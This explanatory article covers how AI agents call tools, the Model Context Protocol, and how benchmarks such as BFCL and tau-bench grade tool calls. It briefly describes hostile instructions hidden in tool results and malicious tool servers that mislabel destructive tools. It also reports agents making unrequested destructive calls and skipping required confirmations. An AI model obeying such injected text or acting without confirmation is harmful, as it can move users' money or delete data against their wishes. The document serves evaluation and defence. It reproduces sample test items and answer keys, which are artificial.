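# Function calling in AI agents: how tool use is evaluated, and the security risks of tool access

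## How does a language model call a function?

Function calling, or tool calling, connects a large language model to other software. The model itself takes in and produces text, so it can explain how to refund a customer but cannot issue the refund. A developer therefore gives it a list of external operations, such as a database query, a payment, or a shell command. The model can reply with a short piece of structured text that names one of these operations and fills in its inputs. Other software then reads that text and runs the operation.

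An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by making such calls in a loop. It writes a call, gets a result back, then writes another call or a final answer. Programmers use agents to edit code and run tests, and companies use them to look up orders and pay out money. The quality of the calls matters a great deal in both cases because software executes them with real permissions, often before anyone has looked at them.

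### The loop, step by step

Suppose an online shop has a support agent on its website with three tools. `get_order(order_id)` looks up an order, `issue_refund(order_id, amount)` pays money back to the customer, and `send_email(to, body)` sends a message. A customer writes that the mug in order A-1042 arrived broken and asks for her money back.

Before any of this, the developer has written a schema for each tool, meaning a machine-readable description of its name, purpose and parameters. In the layout of OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, the schema for the refund tool might look like this:

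```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund all or part of a paid order to the customer.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Order number, e.g. A-1042"
      },
      "amount": {
        "type": "number",
        "description": "Amount to refund, in euros"
      }
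    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The descriptions are written for the model. OpenAI suggests checking whether an intern could use the function correctly from the descriptions alone. The code that moves the money is not included. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, Claude receives only the schema and the result, not the function's implementation.

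Schemas take up space in the model's context. OpenAI inserts them into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, and bills for them like any other input. To improve accuracy, it recommends starting a turn with fewer than 20 functions, though it calls this a soft suggestion.

The runtime, which is the program around the model, now sends the model the three schemas together with the complaint. The complaint gives no price, so the model's first output is a call to `get_order`. The runtime looks the order up and returns what it finds: one mug at €18.50 and one teapot at €42.00, both delivered, plus the customer's email address. All of this joins the model's context, the text it can draw on when it writes, and the model then produces this:

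```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_2",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": "{\"order_id\": \"A-1042\", \"amount\": 18.50}"
}
```

At this point no money has moved. The call is a string of characters, and if the runtime threw it away, nothing would follow. Instead the runtime parses the arguments, finds the function of that name in the shop's code, and sends a request to the payment company with the shop's own credentials, which the model never sees. Then it passes the outcome back:

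```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_2",
  "output": "{\"status\": \"refunded\", \"amount\": 18.50}"
}
```

The shared `call_id` ties the result to the call. In the basic version of the loop, the runtime then resends the original messages along with the model's output and the new result. The model next writes a call to `send_email`, gets a confirmation, and finally writes a couple of sentences to the customer with no call in them. In Anthropic's interface, a field named `stop_reason` determines whether the loop continues. As long as its value is `tool_use`, the runtime runs the tools and repeats the loop. Any other value ends the loop, whether the model has finished its answer, hit a length limit or refused.

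In a refund, the model writes some text and the runtime moves the money, though "the agent refunded the order" is harmless shorthand for this. As Anthropic's guide puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." This matters for working out where a mistake can still be caught. The payment company sees a valid request from the shop and cannot tell whether the model misread something. If the shop's code rejects refunds above the order total, a mistaken call for €1,850 fails, but without that check the customer may well get the money.

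The schema would not have helped there. With `strict` switched on, OpenAI's models reliably produce arguments that fit the schema, so `amount` is always a number and `order_id` is never missing. But 1850 and 18.50 are both valid numbers. Where the application allows it, a better protection is to leave out of the tool's parameters any argument that the code already knows, as OpenAI advises. For example, if the customer opened the chat from the page of a particular order, the refund tool needs no `order_id`, and the model cannot pick the wrong one.

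The results returned to the model also need care. Each result enters the context as plain text, alongside the developer's instructions and the customer's words, and it can carry hostile instructions if an outsider wrote any part of it.

Real systems differ from this picture in two ways. First, some tools have almost no schema. OpenAI also supports custom tools that accept free text, and its example is a tool that runs whatever Python code the model writes. A single call to such a tool can do anything that code can do. Second, the developer doesn't always own the runtime. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, where the loop may repeat several times before the developer's program receives anything. Anthropic says, however, that the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that developers define and run themselves.

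### One call, several calls, several turns

The broken mug case took three calls in sequence because the refund amount came from the result of `get_order`, and the email reported a refund that had already gone through. Google's *Function Calling with the Gemini API* calls this pattern "compositional". A customer who only wants to know whether her parcel has shipped needs a single call. If she asks about two orders at once, the model can write both `get_order` calls in one response, and the runtime can execute them in parallel because neither depends on the other. OpenAI tells developers to write code that can handle several calls in any response, and offers a setting that limits the model to at most one.

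Parallel calls work well for lookups but poorly for steps that depend on each other. If a model requests a refund and a confirmation email in the same response, it writes the email before any result shows whether the refund went through.

A turn is one message from the user plus everything the agent does until it replies, and many tasks run over several turns. For example, a customer might complain about a broken mug and forget to give the order number. The agent should ask her for it without calling a function. The model can do this by default, but a developer can also force a call on every turn, which would rule out the correct response. The customer then replies with the number and adds that she would now prefer a replacement to a refund. A call to `issue_refund` would now be a mistake even if it were well-formed and had the correct order and price, and one would have to read the conversation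 to see why.

### Tools that read and tools that change things

`get_order` only reads data, so running it twice by accident does no harm. `issue_refund` and `send_email` change something outside the conversation, and their effects are hard to undo. If a request to the payment company times out, the runtime often cannot tell whether the refund went through, and trying again may pay the customer twice. Programmers call an operation idempotent if repeating it with the same arguments has no further effect, as with `get_order`. `issue_refund` is not idempotent as defined here.

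Reading tools can still be dangerous when the model also has a tool that sends data. `get_order` brings a customer's email address and purchases into the context, and `send_email` can send anything in the context to whatever address the model writes in the `to` field. Some tools can't be labeled this way because one schema covers both reading and changing data. For example, a shell command can list the files in a folder or delete them.

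### A short history

Researchers used this loop before products made it common. *ReAct* (Yao et al., 2022) prompted a model to alternate between written reasoning and actions such as a Wikipedia search, adding each result to the text before the next step. *Toolformer* (Schick et al., 2023), from Meta, taught tool use through training instead of prompting. The model inserted trial calls to a few tools, including a calculator and a search engine, into ordinary text. The researchers then trained it further on only the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict. A few months later, *Gorilla* (Patil et al., 2023) trained a model to write calls to a large collection of machine-learning interfaces and let it consult their documentation while writing them.

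OpenAI added function calling to its commercial programming interface in June 2023. Developers supplied schemas in JSON, and the model returned a function name and arguments in JSON. Other companies released their own versions. Anthropic's early format, documented in *Legacy tool use*, had developers describe their functions in the prompt. Anthropic later replaced it with a structured format that it described as more reliable. Formats differed between companies, so a connector built for one did not work with another. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard meant to remove the need for separate connectors. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google said in April that it would too.

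### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the connection between the runtime and the tools. Without a standard, connecting every one of ten applications to every one of ten services takes a hundred connectors. If each application and each service implements a shared protocol once, the total is twenty implementations.

In the Model Context Protocol architecture, the application around the model is the host, which acts as the runtime. For each outside service, the host creates a client, a component that communicates with exactly one server. The server is a separate program that offers tools and may run on the same machine or over the internet. The client first sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns the name, description and input schema of each tool, which the host adds to the model's context. When the model writes a call to one of these tools,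 the client forwards it as a `tools/call` request, and the server runs the operation and sends the result back through the client. By design, the server receives only the information it needs, and the full conversation stays with the host.

The model still receives schemas and outputs calls, but the schemas are now written by the server's author instead of the developer who uses the server. The Model Context Protocol specification also allows the list of tools to change over time, so a developer who reviewed it in March may be running something different in June.

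A server can also attach hints to its tools, such as `readOnlyHint` for a tool that only reads and `destructiveHint` for one that may destroy data. By default, a tool without hints counts as potentially destructive. However, the project acknowledged in a blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that many servers ship without the hints, that applications vary in how strictly they apply the defaults, and that a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes the user's files.

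Adoption was quick. A year after the release, Model Context Protocol (2025) reported 97 million downloads a month for its software development kits, and support in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code. By July 2026, downloads had reached nearly half a billion a month, according to the announcement of the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Download counts overstate the use of any software library, because automated builds download the same package repeatedly. The list of products is better evidence of adoption, since it includes products from Anthropic's main competitors. The July version made the protocol stateless. Each request now carries its own version and capability details, so any copy of a server can handle it, which makes it much easier to run servers at scale.

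In December 2025 Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that it had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 305 member organisations in October 2026. Core maintainers review proposed changes to the specification and help decide which ones enter a release. In November 2026 the MCP project moved to two releases a year, with the next one due on 30 March 2027.

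Connecting an existing MCP server would take the shop far less work than building an integration. Its courier and email provider may already publish servers, and if they do not, an independent programmer may have written one. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported more than 10,000 active public servers. Claude's own directory listed just over 950 in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), so most public servers are probably not in that directory.

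A developer who connects a third-party tool server lets a stranger's descriptions into the model's context and a stranger's code handle the arguments, and some servers are malicious. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification warned that tools "represent arbitrary code execution" and required hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. The specification's page on tools only recommended that a human should always be able to deny a call, and it left the design of the user interface to each application. A host can exchange the same messages with a server whether or not it asks the user before running each call.

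## How can a program tell whether a single call is correct?

If an application runs a model's function calls without human approval, its developer needs to know beforehand how often those calls are correct. A few trial conversations aren't enough to measure this, so researchers collect thousands of requests, write down the correct call for each, and use a program called a grader to compare the model's output with it. This works fairly well because a single call is a structured object with few parts, but two reasonable graders can still score the same call differently.

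### What a call can get wrong

In the example of the shop and the broken mug, the model could get the call wrong in several ways. It might call `issue_refund` when the customer only asked how refunds work, or `send_email` when she wanted her money back. It might choose the right tool but write `order` where the schema has `order_id`, or give the amount as the text "18.50 euros" where the schema asks for a number. Or the call might fit the schema but refund €1,850 instead of €18.50.

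Constrained output, such as OpenAI's `strict` setting, rules out errors of form. The usual method is to turn the schema into a grammar. At each step, the software running the model then blocks any word fragment that could not lead to a valid call. This doesn't determine whether the model should make a call at all, and it can rule out a wrong value only where the schema lists the permitted ones.

A check on form can miss many calls with the wrong content. In *PluginEval*, Xu, Julius and colleagues (2026) built a Chinese-language benchmark by having language models propose calls and then filtering them. When they turned off the content filter, the false-positive rate rose from 0% to 78%. The calls fitted the schema and ran, but could return irrelevant results. The 78% figure describes raw proposals in one pipeline, so it doesn't estimate how often finished products fail.

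Xu and colleagues treat a call as three decisions in a fixed order. The model first decides whether the request needs a tool, then whether this particular tool can do what the request asks. If both answers are yes, the model must produce either a valid set of arguments or ⊥, a symbol meaning that the request lacks something the tool requires. If the model should have answered ⊥, a call is wrong even when its arguments look perfect, so a grader that checks only arguments will miss some of the worst errors.

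### Matching a call against accepted answers

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of single calls, from the group at the University of California, Berkeley that trained Gorilla. The grader parses each call into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which represents the structure of code. For a function call, the tree holds the function's name and each argument with its value. The grader compares this tree with a list of accepted answers and never runs the function.

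One BFCL item asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 units and a height of 5 units. It offers the model a single function, `calculate_triangle_area`, with two required integers, `base` and `height`, and an optional string, `unit`. These are the accepted answers:

```json
{
  "calculate_triangle_area": {
    "base": [10],
    "height": [5],
    "unit": ["units", ""]
  }
}
```

Each parameter has a list of accepted values. The empty string at the end of the list for `unit` means the model may leave that parameter out.

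The grader first parses the output into a name and a set of arguments. It checks the name, then checks that every required argument is present and that no argument falls outside the schema. It then checks types and, finally, looks up each value in its list of accepted values. The *BFCL Practical Guide*, an unofficial, AI-generated walkthrough of the code, describes some differences that the grader tolerates. A dot in a function name may become an underscore, because some companies' interfaces rename functions that way. A whole number may stand where the schema asks for a decimal, and the grader ignores spaces and common punctuation inside strings. *APIGen* (2024), a paper on training data for function calling that used BFCL as its test, also describes the core checks on names, required parameters and types.

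| Call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `calculate_triangle_area(base=10, height=5)` | pass | `unit` is optional |
| `calculate_triangle_area(height=5, base=10, unit="units")` | pass | the order of named arguments is irrelevant |
| `triangle_area(base=10, height=5)` | fail | no such function |
| `calculate_triangle_area(base=10)` | fail | `height` is missing |
| `calculate_triangle_area(base=10, height=5, digits=2)` | fail | `digits` is not in the schema |
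| `calculate_triangle_area(base="10", height=5)` | fail | text instead of a number |
| `calculate_triangle_area(base=10, height=5, unit="cm")` | fail | "cm" is not an accepted value |
| `calculate_triangle_area(base=5, height=10)` | fail | both values are in the wrong place |

AST matching is fast, takes little compute, and gives the same result every time. The grader needs only a function's schema, so the function itself doesn't have to exist. Patil and colleagues point out that the method therefore scales easily to thousands of functions.

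The weak point is the list of accepted answers, because whoever writes it has to foresee every correct value. That is easy for the base of a triangle but hard for a place name or a search query. If the list has "New York" but not "NYC", a correct call that uses "NYC" fails. BFCL's own lists contain some mistakes of this kind.

### Running the call instead

A grader can also execute the call. *Granite Code Models* (2024), an IBM paper, describes a version of BFCL that ran the model's call and the reference call and compared the outputs. This catches calls that look right but crash. It also allows more variation in wording, since "NYC" passes if the service recognizes it.

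The two methods disagree on the last row of the table. A triangle with base 5 and height 10 has the same area as one with base 10 and height 5, so the swapped call returns the right answer and passes when outputs are compared. That seems acceptable for a triangle, but a bank transfer with the two accounts swapped would send money in the wrong direction. Comparing outputs might miss this error, since both calls could return "transfer complete". AST matching would catch it, as would a grader that checked the account balances afterwards.

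Execution also depends on services that the benchmark's developers don't control. *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024), which tested IBM's own function-calling model on BFCL, reported "significant brittleness" in the category that called live web services, because some were unavailable and others limited the number of calls. The correct answer can also change over time, as it does for a question about today's weather. Executing some calls, such as one that issues a refund, would have unwanted real effects.

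*Hammer* (2024), a paper on small function-calling models, reproduces part of the BFCL standings of 20 September 2024. All twelve models it lists scored 1 to 13 points higher on execution than on AST matching. This is what one would expect if AST matching rejects some calls that work, though the two scores may rest on different test items, which could explain some of the gap. BFCL nevertheless seems to use AST matching for single calls now. EvalScope, a separate evaluation toolkit, lists the current version's categories in its *bfcl_v4* documentation, and none of them is for executing single calls.

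### Several functions, several calls, or none

BFCL sorts its basic items by how many functions the model can choose from and how many calls it should write. A simple item offers one function and needs one call. A multiple item offers several functions, of which one is right. A parallel item needs several calls to one function, as when a customer asks about two purchases at once. The grader accepts these calls in any order. A parallel multiple item offers several functions and needs several calls.

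When none of the functions can serve a request, such as a question about tomorrow's weather put to the shop's support agent, the right output contains no call. BFCL now labels this irrelevance detection, though older papers call it "relevance detection". *The Breeze 2 Herd of Models* (2025), for example, defines relevance detection as the rate of not generating any call when no function is relevant.

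A program can easily check whether a model wrote a call when it should have written none, but this test was surprisingly hard to pass. In the September 2024 standings that *Hammer* reproduces, the top-ranked model, a version of GPT-4, had an irrelevance score of 61.35%, so it wrote a call in almost four out of ten such cases. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model in fifth place, scored 79.20%.

An irrelevance score should be read alongside the other scores, since a model that never called anything would get 100%. LLM Reference's *BFCL*, a tracker that copies results from the Berkeley board, lists GPT-5 nano at 89.10% on irrelevance, above many larger models, but at only 68.00% on the original single-call items. The high irrelevance score may simply mean that the model calls functions less readily.

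### When the right move is to ask

When a customer leaves out her order number, the agent should ask for it. BFCL's irrelevance items don't measure whether the model asks, only whether it wrote a call.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) scores whether a model chooses the right kind of response, including when it shouldn't call a tool. Every request comes with four prepared responses: a direct answer, a tool call, a follow-up question, and a statement that the model can't answer. All the requests need a tool, so the direct answer is always made up. Of the 3,652 test requests, the right response is a tool call in 1,295, a follow-up question in 1,062, and a statement that the model can't answer with the available tools in 1,295.

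The requests come from user-contributed BFCL items. To create cases that call for a follow-up question, the researchers picked a required parameter and had a language model rewrite the request without it. For the unanswerable cases, they asked for requests close to what the tool does, because BFCL's irrelevant functions are often easy to reject as unrelated to the question. For instance, an agent that can look up student records but not grades might be asked for a student's grades.

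To grade a model, a program computes the probability the model assigns to each of the four responses and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. This makes the result reproducible and removes the need for a judge. However, the model would not necessarily write that response on its own.

The open models that Ross and colleagues tested chose correctly only 43% to 51% of the time. Size made little difference, with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scoring 48.9% with 3 billion parameters and 49.2% with 72 billion. Most models tended not to acknowledge when they couldn't answer. Even when a request came with no tools, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B chose the tool call 57% of the time. These models are from 2024, so the numbers are out of date. The researchers suggest that the problem comes from public training data for tool use, which consists mostly of examples in which a call is right.

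The researchers' own training experiment supports this. They took an 8-billion-parameter model that they had already trained on tool use and trained it further on pairs of good and bad responses. Its score on their test rose from 49.1% to 70.0%, and its rate of calling tools that didn't exist fell from 19% to 1.2%. Its AST score on BFCL stayed at about 62%. Some of the gain could come from the model learning the style of the test, since the same procedure generated the training and test data. But its score on BFCL's irrelevance items, which the researchers had not written, also more than doubled, from 36.3% to 78.1%.

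### All or nothing, or partial credit

When a request needs several calls, the grader has to turn several verdicts into one score. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *UniToolCall*, converted seven public benchmarks, including BFCL, into one format and scored them both ways. Suppose request i has r_i reference calls and the model writes w_i calls, counting an empty one for each call it falls short. Of these, c_i name a correct tool. Over N requests, the two scores for tool choice are:

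$$\text{Strict Precision} = \frac{\text{number of requests with } c_i = w_i = r_i}{N}$$

$$\text{Flexible Precision} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{c_1}{w_1} + \frac{c_2}{w_2} + \dots + \frac{c_N}{w_N}\right)$$

Suppose the right calls are `get_order`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`, but the model writes `get_order`, `create_voucher` and `send_email`. Because one of the three calls is wrong, Strict Precision for this request is 0 and Flexible Precision is 0.67.

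Both look only at tool names. If the model names all three tools correctly and refunds €1,850, it gets full marks on each. A separate score, Strict Parameter Accuracy, requires every argument of a call to be right as well, and would give this request 0.67. (Despite the name, it awards partial credit across calls.)

Models can be much better at choosing a tool than at filling in its arguments. Liang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that chose the right tool from 20 candidates in 93.0% of single-turn requests, but only 31.6% of its calls had exactly the right arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning switched off, scored 62.1% on tool choice and 30.3% on arguments. Since such different models both scored near 30% on arguments, the reference answers may be part of the problem.

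Strict scoring fits what the customer cares about, since two correct calls don't help her if the third sends her money to the wrong place. But it stops being informative when there are many calls. When each whole conversation was scored as a unit, seven of the eight models in the main comparison had a Strict Precision of 0%, while their Flexible Precision ranged from 15.0% to 39.4%. Researchers therefore need the flexible score to see whether training is helping.

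Checkers also differ in how closely a value has to match. Liang and colleagues convert dates to one format, drop capitals and punctuation, and treat the text "40.7128" as equal to the number. These rules would pass the triangle call with `base="10"`, which BFCL fails. Their flexible parameter score goes further and accepts an argument if its word overlap with the reference, measured by ROUGE-L, exceeds 0.7. This would let a wrong house number through. "14 Mill Lane Leeds" scores 0.75 against "12 Mill Lane Leeds" because three of the four words match in order.

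### Which errors are the common ones?

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a model called the wrong function, called functions too often or filled in a wrong value. To separate these errors, Xu and colleagues tested five models from 2025 and 2026 on 2,500 requests that need a call and 500 that don't. An LLM judge, a language model used as a grader, compared each call with the reference answer and assigned each failure to one type of error.

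| Model | Fully correct | Missed call | Parameter error | Spurious call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.6% | 14.0% | 18.5% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 17.7% | 17.4% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.9% | 18.3% | 18.8% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.8% | 24.3% | 20.9% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 33.7% | 17.1% | 33.2% |

The spurious-call column shows a share of the 500 requests that needed no call, and the other columns show shares of the 2,500. Parameter errors vary little from model to model, but missed calls vary a lot and account for most of the gap between the best and worst models.

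GPT-5.4 appears to make the fewest parameter errors partly because it misses some calls, and a call that is never made can't contain a parameter error. Among the requests where it called the required tools, it made a parameter error in about 26%, compared with 21% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Errors in dates and times were the most common kind of parameter error for all five models.

The judge seems reliable enough for this purpose. Three people reviewed 300 of its verdicts and agreed with 94% to 97% of them. They confirmed every missed and spurious call in the sample and disagreed mostly about parameter errors.

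The absolute rates are less reliable. Xu and colleagues designed the requests that need no call to tempt models into making one, and rated a request as hard only if a reference model made a call in every run. A spurious-call rate of 29% on such requests is therefore weak evidence of how often models would make unnecessary calls with ordinary customers. The mix of difficulty matters just as much. When the researchers raised the share of easy items from 40% to 60%, the fully correct share rose by 15 to 21 percentage points for every model.

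### From single calls to an overall score

BFCL began with single calls and has moved steadily away from them. The first leaderboard was online by 13 March 2024, when the programmer Simon Willison linked to it in *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard* (2024) and noted that the Berkeley group's own model was the only non-proprietary one in the top ten. Version 1 had the simple, multiple and parallel items and the AST grader. In August 2024 Gorilla (2024), the Berkeley project that runs the leaderboard, released version 2 with "live" functions and requests, contributed by companies and open-source developers. Version 3 followed later that year with tasks over several turns, which BFCL grades partly by the tools' final state. On 17 July 2025 Gorilla announced version 4, which added web search, memory, and a test of whether a model copes with changes in format.

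Patil and colleagues explain that the move came because the best models already excelled at single-turn calls but still struggled with memory and long tasks. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, a survey by Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), finds the same shift across the field, from checking calls to checking whether the whole task succeeded.

The weights in version 4 reflect this. According to EvalScope, web search and memory, together labelled "agentic", count for 40% of the overall score and multi-turn tasks for 30%. Live items, the original non-live items and irrelevance detection get 10% each. GLM-4.6, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows how the sum works:

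| Part | Score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic (mean of web search 77.50 and memory 55.70) | 66.60 | 40% | 26.640 |
| Multi-turn | 68.00 | 30% | 20.400 |
| Live | 80.90 | 10% | 8.090 |
| Non-live | 87.56 | 10% | 8.756 |
| Irrelevance | 84.96 | 10% | 8.496 |
| Overall | | | 72.38 |

The published formula doesn't state that the agentic score is a simple average of the search and memory scores, but assuming so reproduces GLM-4.6's official total and the total of 69.57 for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

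Single-call correctness therefore counts for only 30% of the overall score, so a model can be good at it and still rank low. Qwen3-32B beats GPT-5.2 by 7 points on non-live items and by almost 12 on live ones, but trails overall, 48.71 to 55.87, mainly because it is far worse at searching the web. A developer whose application makes one lookup per request should compare models by their scores in the single-call categories rather than by the overall score.

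LLM Reference lists 56 model variants as of 26 October 2026, with scores from 7.2 to 77.5. GLM-4.6 is fourth, behind entries at 77.5, 73.2 and 72.5. The Berkeley team ran the GLM-4.6 evaluation itself, but the board with that result was last updated on 12 April 2026, so it lacks newer models. Companies report more recent figures for their own models, each using its own settings. For example, the Indian company Sarvam reported 62.4 for one of its models after leaving out three test items.

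Anyone can run the benchmark, but the summary scores count every skipped category as 0, according to Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the page for its software package. The web search items need an account with an outside search service. Without them, GLM-4.6 would lose 15.5 points and drop from fourth place to about thirteenth, even though its calls on the other items would be the same.

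## How is a task scored when it takes many calls?

Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent to refund her broken mug and tell her whether a second parcel has shipped. The agent can look up either order first, or both at once, and it may read the mug order again before issuing the refund. Each of these sequences completes the task, but a grader that compared the calls one by one with a single reference sequence, in the manner of AST matching, would fail most of them.

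One fix is to list every valid route through the task. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark which calls depend on the results of others, and a program then generated every order that respects those dependencies. In one example, the model must search before it investigates, but it can make the slide at any point. That gives five routes, since the slide call can come before, between or after the other two, or go out together with either. The grader checks the model's calls against these routes until a call fits none of them. However, the list grows fast, since six independent calls made one at a time can go out in 720 orders. A harmless extra lookup also still counts as a mismatch.

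None of the 57 models in that test got more than 15% of conversations fully right, partly because each conversation holds four tasks. The best model, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0, got 61% of single tasks right. If its successes were independent, it would get all four tasks right 14% of the time, which is close to its actual score of 14.5%.

Most benchmarks for long tasks check what the calls led to. In a state-based check, a grader compares the final state of, for example, a shop's database with the state it should be in. A grader can also look for milestones, which are steps that every good route must contain. ToolSandbox scores these along the run, according to *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026). A third method is to check the agent's final answer for certain facts. Some benchmarks combine these methods, because checking only the database would miss a wrong amount given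 to the customer, and checking only the answer would miss a payment that was never made. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test on business software, counts a task as solved only if it passes every applicable check on actions, arguments, final state, the content of the reply, the order of steps, and things that must not happen.

### BFCL's multi-turn tasks

The multi-turn part of BFCL, the Berkeley leaderboard, is the most widely used state-based check on function calling. It has 800 conversations with simulated services, such as a file system, a stock-trading account and a travel agency, which together offer 128 functions. The conversations fall into four categories of 200, all built from the same scenarios.

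In the base category, the agent gets everything it needs. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes the long-context category as adding clutter, such as hundreds of files or thousands of records. The missing-function category removes a necessary function from the tool list for one turn, and the missing-parameter category removes a necessary value from the user's message. In both, the next turn supplies what was missing.

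A conversation passes only if every turn passes. To grade a turn, the checker runs the model's calls on one copy of the service and the reference calls on another. According to Kovalenko and Redchych, who read the checker's code, a turn passes if both copies end in the same visible state and every result returned by the reference calls appears somewhere among the model's results so far. The second condition is there for questions, such as a request for a share price, which change nothing in the account, so the checker can tell only from the returned data whether the model looked up the answer.

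This leaves the agent a good deal of freedom, but Liu and Han (2026) point out in *Asking Earns Nothing* that a model can still fail for writing a value in another notation or finishing a piece of work one turn earlier than scripted. Extra calls don't lower the score, so a model that deletes a file and recreates it scores the same as one that left it alone.

Kovalenko and Redchych measured the effect of these unpenalized calls by replaying the logged runs of 11 open models and also failing any conversation with wasteful or unrequested calls. The order of the models hardly changed, but the leader lost 14.5 points to destructive calls beyond those in the reference. A function counted as destructive if any one of four annotators judged it so, and the category covered deleting data, moving money, sending messages and even pressing a car's brake pedal. Not all of the lost points therefore reflect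 serious harm, but they do show that two runs with the same final state can differ in ways a user would care about.

A more serious weakness is that the user's messages in these conversations are fixed in advance, so the user never answers the model's questions. In the base category, 322 of the 734 reference turns include a destructive call, never preceded by a request for confirmation. A model that asks "Shall I delete it?" and waits has made no call on a turn that needed one, so it fails the whole conversation.

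The missing-function and missing-parameter categories are meant to test whether a model asks for what is missing, but according to Liu and Han, they don't reward asking. If a user tells the agent to buy shares without naming the company, a careful model asks which one, while a careless model picks a company and places the order. The reference for this turn contains no calls, and the checker skips any turn with an empty reference, so neither response directly affects the score. The careless order can still affect it later through the state it leaves behind. A model that asks once more before buying fails. BFCL's developers once checked this turn, but they removed the check eight days later and said they would assess whether the model performs correctly once it has the information.

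Liu and Han scored the decision to act or hold back by pairing each incomplete request with its complete version from the base category. A good model should act on the complete version and hold back on the incomplete one. On 223 such pairs, GPT-5.4 acted on 83.4% of the complete requests and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones. Its average of 80.7% was the best of seven models. A model that always acts, or never does, would get 50%. On the official score for the same incomplete items, GPT-5.4 ranked sixth of seven with 32.7%, while a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model got 52.5%.

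They then added one line to GPT-5.4's input telling it to act without asking. Its official score on the missing-parameter category rose from 31.5% to 45.0%, but it also tried to change something on 22.8% of the incomplete turns, up from 11.4%, and its decisions overall showed no detectable improvement. BFCL's multi-turn score therefore fairly measures how well a model carries out clear instructions. A developer who wants an agent that checks before making a payment should not choose one by this score, because it might lead them to the wrong one.

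### A customer who answers back

To give an agent credit for asking good questions, a benchmark needs a user who can reply. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a second language model to play the customer. The τ (tau) stands for "tool-agent-user". Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, released the benchmark in June 2024.

The agent under test has tools that read and write a database, and a written policy it must follow. The airline policy, for example, forbids changes to a basic economy ticket and allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking. A customer who wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles can't change a basic economy ticket, but if she booked it yesterday evening, the agent may be able to cancel it and book a new one. The tools enforce some rules by returning an error when the agent breaks them, while other rules exist only in the policy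 text.

The simulated customer gets a private instruction. In one retail task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of the two, she prefers whatever saves the most money, and she wants to know the savings both ways. The agent can approach this conversation however it likes. To pass, it must make exactly one change to the database, the return of the water bottle to the right credit card, and its messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The reward for a run is the product of the two checks:

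$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

Each factor is 0 or 1, so a correct return with a wrong figure scores 0.

This works only if every task has a single correct outcome. If the instruction didn't say which card Mei Davis prefers, the simulated customer might name a different card in each run, and a good agent would fail. The researchers therefore ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the tasks it rarely or never solved.

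Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a check of the final database can't detect whether the agent broke a rule about what must happen first. For example, the policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before a return. An agent that skips this step but returns the right bottle still passes, because it leaves the same database behind.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

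An agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, because both its messages and the customer's vary. To measure this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If eight customers have the same problem, pass^8 is the probability that the agent solves it for all eight.

The older measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. It suits problems where a test can pick out a successful attempt afterwards, as unit tests do for code. It is less useful for tasks like refunding a customer, where a shop can't make several attempts and keep only the best one.

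To estimate both, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. For T tasks:

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$, also written C(n,k), is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The pass^k fraction is thus the share of all such picks in which every run succeeded. Take a single task with 8 runs and 6 successes:

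| k | pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 15/28 = 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 15/70 = 0.21 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 |

Only two of the eight runs failed, so any four runs include at least one success and pass@4 is 1, even though the agent scores poorly on the same task by the other measure.

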